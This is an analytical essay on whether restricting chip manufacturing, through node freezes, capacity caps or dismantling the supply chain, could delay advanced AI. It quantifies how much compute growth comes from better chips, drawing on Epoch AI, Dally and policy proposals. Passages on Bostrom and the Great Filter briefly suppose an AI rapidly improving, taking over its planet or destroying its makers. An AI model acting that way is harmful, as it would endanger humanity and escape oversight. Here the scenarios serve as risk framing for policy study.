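# Whether slowing general semiconductor progress could delay advanced AI

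## What chip progress is and how AI depends on it

Semiconductor progress is the continuing improvement in how much calculation a piece of silicon can do and how little that calculation costs. Artificial intelligence depends on this progress because today's leading AI systems learn by performing enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Researchers call the amount of calculation "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Systems trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Some people who fear advanced AI have therefore proposed delaying it by slowing the whole chip industry through lawful means, such as restricting the best manufacturing equipment or limiting new factories.

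### Making an AI chip

Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides chipmaking into design, fabrication and packaging. Designers at a company such as Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, spend a year or longer turning a list of requirements into the physical layout of a circuit. They draw the layout for one manufacturing process, using rules and data that the factory supplies, so a finished design cannot simply move to a different process.

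Chips are made in factories called fabs. A fab takes in wafers, discs of very pure silicon that usually measure 300 mm across, and builds circuits on them layer by layer. The central step is lithography, in which a machine shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, a plate that works like a stencil, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and etching removes some of the material under the gaps. The fab then washes off the remaining coating and repeats the process for the next layer. A complete chip takes hundreds of steps. Because the fab processes each wafer as a whole, it can form trillions of transistors, the microscopic switches that do the calculating, in a short time.

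The smallest pattern a machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and the numerical aperture of its optics, which is roughly the width of the cone of light they gather. *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024) gives figures for machines from ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced ones. Its sharpest deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. The switch to EUV reduced the smallest printable feature from more than 30 nanometres to 13, and ASML quotes 8 for its latest type of machine. Fabs use EUV only for a chip's most intricate layers and print the rest with DUV.

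After fabrication, usually at a different site, workers cut the wafer into separate chips, test them and encase the good ones. This step, called packaging, was once considered routine, but it now determines a good deal of an AI chip's performance. An AI processor sits next to stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, joins the processor and memory on a thin silicon wiring layer using a technique it calls CoWoS.

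AI uses a much larger share of some of these inputs than of others, so the effect of a chip policy on AI depends on which input it limits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that the four leading US designers of AI chips took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers (the ones that carry processors) in 2024 and 2025. Much of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. The same four designers took 80–85% of CoWoS capacity, even after TSMC had expanded it, and nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025. Epoch expects AI's share of logic wafers to grow, but at its 2025 level, a limit on advanced logic fabs would have mostly restricted the supply of other chips. The AI chip designers could outbid phone makers, so they would probably have been the last to run short.

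### Nodes, Moore's law and price-performance

Each generation of manufacturing process is called a node. A newer node fits more transistors into a given area or uses less power per operation. TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018, at 5 in 2020, at 3 in 2022 and at 2 in the last quarter of 2025. Its roadmap runs to a node called A12 in 2029, Semiconductor Engineering reported from the company's 2026 symposium. The nanometre figures once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that they no longer match any physical dimension, though a smaller number still means a more advanced process.

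A single step to a newer chip manufacturing process brings smaller gains than the process names suggest. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC designed its 2-nanometre process to offer 10–15% more speed than its improved 3-nanometre process at the same power, or 25–30% less power at the same speed, with about 15% more transistors in the same area.

Moore's law, the best-known description of this progress, is an observation about the number of transistors on a chip, though people often apply it more broadly. It began with manufacturing cost. Moore (1965), *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explains that adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, until defects spoil too many chips. The number of components per chip at which each one cost least was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year, so Moore extrapolated it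 to 65,000 by 1975. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, reports that he slowed the forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years. It describes the prediction as self-fulfilling because the industry adopted it as a goal. Moore's law held partly because companies spent the money needed to meet that goal.

Transistor density has since grown more slowly than that. Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law* gives TSMC's density as 3.4 million transistors per square millimetre in 2004 and 138.2 million in 2020. That is a fortyfold gain, or a doubling about every three years.

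Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. It depends on density, but also on circuit design, memory, packaging and the seller's profit margin. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that newer nodes and specialisation for AI both make chips more cost-effective. The combined effect over several generations is large. Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016, after inflation, but Epoch AI estimates that it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar.

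Price-performance can also improve without a new node. Epoch scores chips' price-performance relative to the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, which scores 1 at its 2025 price. The H100 scored 0.80 at the start of 2023, and the rise to 1 came entirely from a fall in its real price. Nvidia's GB300 scores 2.33, although Nvidia does not move to the 3-nanometre node until its next generation, Rubin. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' price and avoids Nvidia's margin. These scores use each chip's theoretical peak speed, which real workloads do not reach.

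### The arithmetic of training

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give a simple way to work out from the hardware how much compute a training run used:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time

Processors reach only a share of their peak speed because they spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts the typical share for large runs at 30–50%. For example, OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 Nvidia A100s for GPT-4. If each had a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and ran at 40% of that peak for 90 days, the total would be about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, through a combination of more chips, longer runs and better chips.

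Because the terms multiply, a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. If every chip were half as fast, a company could still do the same training run by using twice as many chips or training for twice as long. But these substitutions have limits. Twice as many chips need twice the packaging and memory, and usually much more electricity. The share of peak speed cannot pass 100%, so a run at 40% can become at most 2.5 times faster, and in practice far less. A run that lasts for years will be using outdated methods by the time it finishes.

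Companies also need compute to run trained models for their users. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business that this accounts for 80–90% of the AI workload. The number of chips, their speed and the share of that speed achieved also limit this work, so a chip shortage would limit how widely companies could use AI, even if they had enough chips for one big training run.

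A model's capability depends on methods and data as well as compute. Researchers keep finding methods and data that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a given level of performance needs, and effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If a developer doubles its compute within a year while better methods triple what each operation achieves, its effective compute grows sixfold.

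Base year: 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP × 1 = 1 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP
Next year: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP × 3 = 6 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP

If the developer's compute had not grown, the second line would be 3 × 10²⁵. With a complete halt in hardware, the developer would have had half as much effective compute that year as it otherwise would, but still three times as much as before. The threefold algorithmic gain is an assumption, though a realistic one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates algorithmic gains of around 3× a year, based on the falling price of running models at a fixed benchmark score. Gains in training may differ.

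### Four kinds of restraint

Talk of "slowing down chips" runs together at least four policies, and they touch different terms of the identity.

| Restraint | What it does | Term it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the node | Fabs may not move to a newer process than today's | Operations per second per chip |
| Capping new fab capacity | Existing fabs carry on, but nobody adds to total output | Number of chips, by stopping growth in yearly output |
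| Cutting existing capacity | Fabs close or produce less than they do now | Number of chips, by lowering yearly output |
| Restricting only AI chips | Rules limit the making, sale or use of AI chips and leave other chips alone | Number of AI chips or, depending on the rule, their speed, the share of it achieved or the training time |

General restraint slows or caps chip progress for every use. It includes freezing the process node, capping new manufacturing capacity and cutting existing capacity. AI-specific restraint restricts only AI chips.

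Under a node freeze, designers could still do more with the transistors they have, as Nvidia did between the H100 and the GB300. But newer nodes use less power per operation, so where electricity limits a data centre, a freeze would also mean less computing from the same supply.

How soon a cap on new chipmaking capacity would slow AI depends heavily on which capacity it covers. If it covers only fabs for advanced logic, AI companies can outbid other customers for wafers for some time. If it also covers HBM and CoWoS lines, it would affect AI almost immediately, because AI already uses nearly everything those lines produce. The broader cap would therefore act almost like a restriction on AI alone, even if it were written as a general one.

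Caps and cuts both limit the supply of new chips, but training runs use chips that data centres already own, so even drastic cuts have less effect at first than they might seem to. According to Epoch's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of all the computing power sold so far. If fabs then produced half as much the next year, the total stock would still grow by about 30%, compared with 150% in a normal year, before subtracting the chips that owners retire.

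AI-specific restraint can take several forms. Sastry and colleagues discuss a yearly quota on the production of AI compute, which would limit the number of chips, and limits on how fast AI chips can exchange data with chips outside a small approved group. The data limits would reduce the share of each chip's speed that a very large cluster could achieve, without slowing the chip itself. Governments could also regulate training runs directly, whatever hardware the developer owns.

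None of the four policies acts directly on algorithmic efficiency, and the three general ones leave developers free to train for longer.

### What would make restraint viable

Showing that a policy would slow AI a little is not enough to recommend it. A restraint on chips is viable if it meets four conditions:

1. It delays AI by a useful amount.
2. The delay does not undo itself.
3. Someone can impose it.
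4. Its cost is acceptable compared with the alternatives.

A delay is useful only if it gives people enough time to act, for example by doing safety research or passing new laws. If chip progress had to stop for ten years to postpone a dangerous system by three months, the policy would fail even if the reasoning behind it were sound. Most of the delay would also disappear if the postponed chip advances all reached production together once the restraint ended, or if developers saved up hardware and methods in the meantime and then used them all at once. AI might then reach a given level only slightly later than it would have anyway, and progress more abruptly on the way there.

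Imposing the restraint requires authority over the right companies, and rivals must also hold back. Sastry and colleagues warn that a country or company that slows down alone may achieve little in a competitive field. Reversing the restraint is also difficult. They note that a quota on AI chips would discourage investment in fabs, which take years and many billions of dollars to build, so lifting the quota might not bring extra chips for several years.

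The last condition is that no less expensive policy would delay advanced AI by as much. Slowing chip progress in general raises the price of computing for hospitals, carmakers and phone buyers who have nothing to do with advanced AI. That could still be worthwhile, but if a rule on AI chips alone would cause as much delay, the broader policy fails this condition even if it meets the other three.

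## The arguments for holding back chips in general

The case for slowing chips is older than the AI systems that people now want to delay, and one of its most detailed early versions was mainly about something else. In 2012 the essayist Gwern Branwen asked in *Slowing Moore’s Law* whether governments could delay whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in enough detail for a computer to run it as a program. The argument goes:

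1. Brain emulation needs enormous computing power.
2. Computers will become that powerful only if Moore's law continues.
3. Moore's law continues only if companies keep building more advanced fabs and selling cheap chips from them in huge numbers.
4. These fabs are so few and so expensive that governments can control them.
5. Governments could therefore delay brain emulation by regulating fabs worldwide.

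For the first premise, Branwen cites estimates ranging from 10¹⁸ operations per second, for a model of how groups of neurons behave, to 10⁴³, for one that tracks single molecules. Under forecasts at the time, supercomputers would reach the lower figure by 2019 and the higher one by 2111. The policy might have had anywhere from seven years to a century to work, depending on how much detail an emulation needed.

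Branwen argues that nobody had seriously tried to stop Moore's law, so the fact that it had by then held for about sixty years is weak evidence that it would be hard to stop. Governments had subsidised chip research during the Cold War and afterwards, and the main chipmaking countries had seen no major wars. Determined states have also abandoned useful technologies before, as when Ming China gave up its ocean voyages and Tokugawa Japan suppressed firearms. But each of those governments was acting within its own borders, while a rule on fabs would have to hold in several rival countries.

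The alternative to brain emulation is AI built from scratch. Branwen thought it might need as much computing power as an emulated brain, or far less if somebody found algorithms more efficient than the ones evolution produced. Faster hardware would therefore favour emulation, while new mathematical insight would favour AI. Slowing chip progress would make AI more likely to come first, which would help only if emulations were the greater danger. Branwen reports that many people did think emulations dangerous but leaves open whether they were right, and states that he is not making the case for acting, since slower economic growth leads to deaths.

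An earlier proposal, which Branwen found only after writing the essay, did aim at AI. Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, argued that governments should ban the production of faster computers. He expected that a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could take the last step to a dangerous AI, and that nobody could stop the necessary knowledge from spreading. But advanced chips require large investments, many kinds of specialist and very precise machinery. His precedent was nuclear fuel, which governments control fairly well. Making the fuel is much harder than building a bomb from it.

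However, Berglas also believed that the obstacle to AI was rarely hardware and usually that programmers did not know how to write the software. He guessed that a machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop computer would probably be at least as powerful as the brain. He reasoned that desktops could already understand speech almost as well as people, a task that he thought occupied well over 0.01% of the brain. If he was right, a ban on faster chips would have come too late, because anyone could link together enough of the existing ones. He recognized this problem and proposed that, ideally, governments would make new processors weaker and destroy the old ones, leaving people with something like a 1990 desktop computer with 1 megabyte of memory.

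A forum post titled *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans* proposes a similar limit, about 2 megabytes of storage. The limit is so low because the writer does not know how much computing a dangerous AI would need and must leave a very wide margin. A limit that low would abolish most of the chip industry rather than slow it. According to a note in Branwen's essay, Berglas himself later gave up on the idea and no longer thought that anyone could effectively restrict hardware.

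### How scaling changed the target

Then scaling worked. Developers got more capable AI in large part by training on far more compute, so AI built from scratch turned out to be hungry for hardware after all. The chips that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 had a combined peak speed of about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, several times the lowest figure that Branwen cites for emulating a brain. (The comparison is loose, because AI chips do less precise arithmetic than traditional supercomputers.)

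This changed how Branwen's argument could be used. In 2012, slowing chips looked like a way to let AI arrive before brain emulation. If "advanced AI" replaces "brain emulation" in the first premise, the same steps now lead to a policy for delaying AI.

The argument is weaker for AI than for brain emulation in one respect. An emulation has to reproduce a particular brain, so once you know how much detail that takes, you know roughly how much computing it needs. AI has no fixed requirement, because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) also considers the possibility that a conceptual breakthrough could suddenly let advanced AI run on far less hardware. Advanced AI may need enormous computing power with today's methods but not with those of ten years from now, and a policy that halts chip progress would not prevent that change.

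### Bostrom on faster hardware

Even if slower chips would delay AI, the delay might not be good. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that faster hardware progress is probably undesirable on balance. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises his reasons.

The simplest argument is that faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, when people have had less time to prepare for it. Plentiful hardware also lets developers use brute force to build systems they understand less well. It makes a hardware overhang more likely, meaning a large stock of compute that AI could start using immediately. AI might then improve very quickly, leaving people less time to respond and less chance to limit how much hardware it could access. Plentiful hardware would also make it easier for small projects to compete, and Bostrom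 expected them to be less careful.

Bostrom also saw some advantages in faster hardware. A very fast transition makes it more likely that a single power ends up in charge, which he counted as a benefit in some ways. Better computers had also made the internet possible, and with it much of the discussion of AI risk, though he thought existing hardware was probably already good enough for such uses. The reading group's guide is sceptical, since people in the 1960s could just as easily have thought they had plenty of computing power.

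Behind this weighing lies a distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk is the danger of remaining in a situation, so it adds up with every year of waiting. While the world waits for advanced AI, it could still suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Step risk is the danger of the transition to advanced AI, which the world faces once, whenever it happens. If a successful transition would put an end to the other dangers, the chance of getting through everything is:

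chance of survival = (1 − state risk per year)^(years of waiting) × (1 − step risk)

Suppose, for illustration, that the transition would carry a 10% risk today and that slowing chips postpones it by ten years. If the state risk is 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting adds a risk of about 1%, and the delay is worthwhile if people use it to bring the step risk below about 9.1%. If the state risk is 1% a year, they would have to bring the step risk below 0.5%. Bostrom judged the state risk to be low compared with the step risk, which is why delay looked good to him. Someone more worried about pandemics could accept his reasoning and still want faster chips.

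Kenzi Amodei argued in the reading group that Bostrom had given too little weight to state risk. There are about 10²² stars within view and no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them, so some obstacle, known as the Great Filter, must stop nearly all of them from producing one. It could lie in the past, if life hardly ever begins, or in the future. On one way of reasoning from the fact that we exist, it probably lies ahead, because we are more likely to find ourselves at this stage if many civilisations reach it. But it is probably not the kind of AI that Bostrom feared, because an AI that took over its planet and then colonised space would be as visible as aliens who had colonised space themselves. The filter would then be some other danger, probably one that comes before AI, which adds to the state risk.

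Members of the group replied that an AI could destroy its makers without ever going into space. One commenter thought that the known dangers, even added together, were not nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which suggests that the filter is behind us. It is also hard to see why reaching AI a few years earlier, by not slowing chips, would save our civilisation, since a filter this strong would have stopped those that hurried towards AI as well as those that did not.

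Bostrom's verdict gives moral weight to everyone who might ever live, while the other case for speed counts only people who already exist. For them, delay looks much worse, because most will die within a century unless some advanced technology saves them, and AI might provide it. The guide replies that this view supports speed less than it seems to. Once people now alive have a reasonable chance of very long lives, they also have much more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should be careful about trading safety for speed. How large a delay they should accept depends on how much safer it makes the transition, which is the same unknown as before.

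### Later proposals aimed at AI

By the 2020s, holding back chips had become one of several proposed ways to slow AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists cutting the compute available for AI, for example by regulating chip production and trade, alongside persuading researchers to stop and publishing less. Grace argues that restraint with technology is not radical. The world makes little use of human cloning or geoengineering, and US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. She also suspects that people dismiss a delay as worthless just because it cannot last forever.

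Her examples are good evidence that economic value does not make a technology unstoppable. But most are products or lines of research that a regulator can block without affecting much else. Chips are an input to almost every industry, so far more people would have a reason to resist restrictions on them. Nuclear power, also on her list, is a closer match, but a country that rejects it can generate electricity from other fuels.

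*What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a short forum post, raises the possibility that chip companies might act without governments. If the leaders of Nvidia, AMD and TSMC came to believe that AI was dangerous, they might cut production of AI processors by 95% for a few years, or stop improving their speed. The writer guesses that this might delay advanced AI by a few months or a year, or not at all. As one reply points out, it amounts to asking Nvidia to stop functioning as a business, and any company that did not hold back would make a fortune. The companies least likely to hold back might also care least about safety.

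In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a pause on large training runs that applied only in the West and did not restrict new chips. He found its effect on catastrophic risk ambiguous, because AI development might move to countries with looser rules, and because more hardware would be available when training resumed, so AI could catch up quickly. He thought that in a world united around reducing catastrophic risk, a much better policy would be a global, lasting and enforced pause on the most advanced AI, including a moratorium on developing and producing some types of computing hardware.

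Christiano added that the world is not united in that way, that the policy would have significant downsides, and that governments seemed unlikely to adopt it without much clearer evidence of serious risk. He was instead advocating responsible scaling policies, in which a developer sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities would make it pause until it had better protections, with regulation to follow. He also wanted the hardware moratorium to go with a pause in training, so his argument doesn't imply that slowing chips would help much while developers went on training as fast as they could.

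People discussing his post also disagreed about how much extra time is worth. One commenter estimated that a strong international treaty would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%, partly because making AI safe might be too hard and partly because treaties are hard to enforce. Christiano replied that a world that had halted a $10 trillion industry for years over safety would not be behaving normally. He estimated that low and high effort in such a world would differ by a factor of about a thousand. If he is right, much of the benefit of a pause comes from the alarm that made it possible, and a government that slowed chip progress quietly or for an unrelated reason would get the delay without the effort.

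### Dismantling the supply chain

In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger proposed that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He argues that AI progress depends on huge investments in hardware, that a handful of companies in the United States and friendly countries control the essential steps in making the best chips, and that most AI chips sit in data centres, which need too much electricity and cooling to be easy to hide. He concludes that governments could halt AI progress by shutting down this supply chain under an international agreement.

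Under the agreement, countries could check on one another. Krueger thinks that if the United States and China joined, that might be enough to get other countries to join. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people to hand in unregistered chips, perhaps at well above the market price. The target is AI, but in practice the agreement would hold back chips in general, because the fabs that make AI chips mostly make chips for other uses. Krueger expects other users to lose little, because phones and laptops have not improved much lately.

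He makes two claims for the plan that are worth testing. The first is that it needs much less surveillance than policing software. He fears that if dangerous AI gets steadily cheaper to build, governments will end up watching everyone who owns a computer. Under his plan, they would watch factories, data centres and perhaps former industry workers.

This argument is convincing as long as a dangerous system needs a whole data centre. If such a system takes 25,000 chips today and better methods cut that number to a third each year, after five years it would take about 100, which would fit in an ordinary building. Inspectors would then have to account for almost every chip that had escaped the buyback, and the search would begin to look like the surveillance that Krueger wants to avoid. Closing the fabs would still help, because nobody could replace the hidden chips as they wore out, and methods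 might improve more slowly with less hardware for experiments. But the advantage of closing them shrinks with time, and in the early years, when it is largest, governments could get much of it by inspecting big data centres and leaving the fabs open.

Even the modest version requires someone to enforce it across borders. *AI pause will likely backfire* opposes a worldwide pause even if countries could agree on one, partly over concerns about the global government it would require. Krueger imagines something more like arms control between states. That objection applies less to his plan if the great powers want it to work, but much more if one of them has to be forced to comply.

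He also claims that the plan works less well the longer governments delay it, because chips accumulate, more people learn how to make them, and the AI models that anyone can download keep improving. Recent growth in AI compute supports the first of these reasons. At that rate, a government that waits two years has about six times as much compute to collect. If each dangerous training run also needs only a ninth as much compute by then, the stock is enough for 56 times as many runs.

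Krueger's argument about the factories is weaker. Closing them cuts off new supply whenever it happens, and it is not obvious that advanced chipmaking will spread, since Branwen expected rising costs to concentrate it further. Waiting might also help politically. If Christiano is right that governments will not restrict hardware without much clearer evidence of danger, an agreement may become possible only after much more hardware exists. Krueger's point is a reason to prepare early, for instance by tracking who owns AI chips, but it does not make an early agreement more likely.

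### The premises still to prove

The proposals to restrict hardware are all bets that chips are easier to control than ideas. Berglas thought a few programmers could finish an AI but could never build a fab, and Krueger's plan rests on much the same contrast. The bet is sensible because methods can spread in a file or in somebody's head, while a fab is one of the largest things people build.

But controlling chips is useful only if it also controls AI, and these authors give reasons to expect that effect without measuring it. They had little evidence for their guesses about the size of the delay. Berglas hoped for a delay of a few decades or centuries, while the hope in the post about pausing GPU production was for a delay of a few months or a year. Some of that gap comes from the policies, since destroying most of the world's computers is a bigger step than not making new GPUs. The rest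 arises because neither author knew how much of the growth in AI compute comes from better chips and new fabs, how far developers could compensate by spending more or improving their methods, or how much later AI would reach a given level with less compute.

None of these writers shows that holding back all chips would delay AI more than holding back AI chips alone. Berglas didn't need to show this in 2008 because he thought that any computer might be enough for AI. Christiano spoke of "some types of computing hardware", and Grace of compute for AI. Krueger would start with the most advanced chips and include others only if the restrictions missed too much compute.

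## How much of AI's growth in compute comes from better chips and new fabs

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown because developers spend more on each run and because each dollar of hardware provides more computation. A freeze on chip progress would stop only part of this growth. The size of that part depends on how much each cause contributes, which is measured on a logarithmic scale because their effects multiply.

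### Splitting the growth of training compute

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and price-performance grows 1.4-fold. Everything else must then grow 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6-fold. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the share that comes from better chips is:

ln 1.4 ÷ ln 5 = 0.34 ÷ 1.61 = 21%

Current estimates give better chips a slightly higher share of compute growth. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5x a year. It also estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Better chips therefore supply ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5, or 25%, of the growth, and higher spending supplies 78%. The total exceeds 100% because the trends come from different data. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the annual gain in performance per dollar is 36% to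 66%, so the chips' share could be from 19% to 31%.

Higher spending pays both for more chips and for using them longer. An analysis by Epoch AI separates the two by looking at the hardware used rather than the amount spent. It covers 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten that had used the most compute at the time of its release.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of growth |
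|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 38% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 31% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 25% |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 1.1x | 7% |

The estimate in the last row is weak, since only 22 of the models had usable data, and Epoch leaves it out of its main results. Chip speed also differs from price-performance, because faster chips cost more. Still, both methods give about a quarter.

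AI supercomputers provide a third check. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, while their cost doubled every 13 months. Higher spending therefore explains 9/13, or 69%, of the growth in performance, and better performance per dollar explains the other 31%.

If chips had stopped improving, training compute could still have grown about 3.5-fold a year for as long as developers could fund it. Part of that growth comes from longer training runs, but Epoch AI suggests that their contribution may end after 2027. Developers would then need more chips to maintain the same pace.

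### How much of the chip gain comes from the manufacturing process

Freezing the node would stop only part of that quarter, because chips also improve through better design. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, breaks down the gains in how fast his own company's single chips can run AI models. The K20X of 2012 could perform about 4 trillion operations per second, and the H100 can perform 4,000 trillion, a thousandfold gain in about ten years. The shares in the last column are calculated using the same logarithms as before.

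| Source of gain | Gain | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16x | 40% |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5x | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2x | 10% |

The gain from number formats comes from storing each number in fewer bits, which works because AI models tolerate rough arithmetic. By Dally's figures, an 8-bit multiplication uses 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 3.7 for a 32-bit one. Fetching and decoding any instruction uses about 30 picojoules, twenty times the energy of a simple multiply-and-add. Specialised instructions spread this overhead across far more arithmetic by multiplying whole blocks of numbers at once. The gain from sparsity comes from skipping multiplications by zero.

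Moving from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one contributed only 2.5x. Dally updated the list a year later in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), when the total gain had reached about 5,000x in twelve years. He raised the contribution from the process to 3x and from number formats to 32x, and added 2x for size, because Nvidia's B200 joins two of the largest pieces of silicon that a lithography machine can print. The process still accounts for 13% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The 2x for size differs from the other gains because a chip with twice the silicon uses twice as much of a wafer.

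The 13% does not apply directly to Epoch's price-performance trend. Epoch multiplies a chip's operations by the number of bits in each, so switching to shorter numbers does not count as a gain, and it also excludes the gain from sparsity. Removing those two gains and the doubled silicon from Dally's list leaves 12.5x from instructions and 3x from the process, so the process supplies about 30% of the kind of gain that Epoch measures.

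Even 30% could be too low for the node's share. A newer node gives designers room for more circuits, so some of the gain that Dally attributes to instructions may depend on the node. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, attributes a much larger share to the node. He projected that Nvidia's Rubin chip would do 2.5 times as much calculation as the H100 per unit of silicon area, and attributed 1.7x to the single step from the 4-nanometre to the 3-nanometre process, which makes the node's share 58%.

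Dean's figure is a forecast for one chip over a period that includes a change of node. Nvidia's GB300 already offers more than twice the H100's performance per dollar without such a change. This makes 30% the better guess for the node's share of chip improvement over several generations, with 58% as a high case. If better chips supply a quarter of the growth in training compute, the node itself supplies about 7% to 14% of that growth.

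### How long design gains can continue

Some of the past gains from design will not repeat. Nvidia has already gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, and a number cannot have less than one bit, so at most two halvings remain. Using the same bits better could still help. Dally proposes spacing the values logarithmically, which cuts the worst rounding error of 4-bit numbers from 33% to 9%. He also gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that small values are not rounded to zero because of large ones in other groups.

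The gain from specialised instructions is nearly used up. By Dally's figures, instruction overhead is down to 16–22% of the energy of the arithmetic, so removing all of it would make this part of the chip at most about a fifth more efficient. Reducing data movement could save more energy. Reading a number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, compared with 5 from a small memory beside the circuits that use it.

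Nvidia researchers tested several of these ideas on a chip made with a 5-nanometre process. It performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times the H100's rate. A full product would be much less efficient, because the test chip was a tiny circuit running 4-bit arithmetic at its lowest voltage on inputs that were half zeros.

In 2024, Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware another ten times more efficient. Price-performance growing at 49% a year would take nearly six years to rise tenfold. This estimate is rough because energy efficiency is not the same as price, and Dally has an incentive to be optimistic. But it suggests that design improvements could sustain this pace for about five years after a node freeze, but not for close to ten.

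### A frozen node

If node improvements supply 30% of the 1.49x annual growth in price-performance, freezing the node would reduce growth to 1.49 to the power of 0.7, or 1.32x a year. If they supply 58%, growth would fall to 1.18x a year.

| Compute per dollar, relative to today | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 7.3x | 54x |
| Freeze, node supplied 30% of the gain | 4.0x | 16x |
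| Freeze, node supplied 58% of the gain | 2.3x | 5.4x |

After five years, developers would have to spend 1.8 to 3.2 times as much to get the compute they would otherwise have had, and after ten years, 3.4 to 10 times as much. The 16x in the middle row may also be too high, because it assumes that design gains continue at their old pace. If those gains stopped at tenfold, developers would have to spend 5.4 times as much after ten years.

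The table overstates the freeze's early effect. TSMC already makes chips at 2 nanometres, but most AI chips are only now moving to 3, so their designers could still move to 2 under the freeze. They would lose access to A16, the next process, which TSMC built for AI and other demanding computing, and to A14, which TSMC plans to bring into volume production in 2028.

After ten years of frozen nodes, the gap would be 3.4x. Spending on training has recently grown by about that much every year, so as long as that continues, a developer could close the gap with one extra year of spending growth.

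### The world's supply of AI chips

Spending more only helps if there are more chips to buy. Epoch AI measures the world's supply in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The total in its database had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Capacity has since been growing about 2.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the total would reach roughly 40 million by the end of 2026, the same number Dean forecast in April 2025.

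Better chips account for a larger share of the growth in total AI computing power than of the growth in the largest training runs. Sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, and better chips account for ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.5, or 44%, of that growth. Dean's forecast splits the growth by silicon area instead of dollars. It has performance per unit of area improving 1.35x a year and total area growing 1.65x, so better chips account for 37%.

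Better chips and new fabs account for a smaller share of compute growth in the largest training runs because the leading developers have also been getting a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, a 4.5-fold increase that brought it to about 12% of the world's stock. If OpenAI kept growing at that rate while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would need every AI chip in the world in under four years. The leading developers' growth must therefore slow towards that of the total supply, which depends more on chip progress and new fabs.

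### Taking wafers from other products

AI companies could add compute for years without many new fabs because AI chips initially used so little of existing fabs' output. Dean estimated that they used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre production in 2023. He thought wafer supply was very unlikely to hold AI back before the end of 2027.

That forecast failed early. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that 3-nanometre wafers were one of the tightest limits on AI by March 2026. Nvidia, Google and Amazon had all moved their main AI chips towards that process at about the same time. The analysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and projects 86% for 2027.

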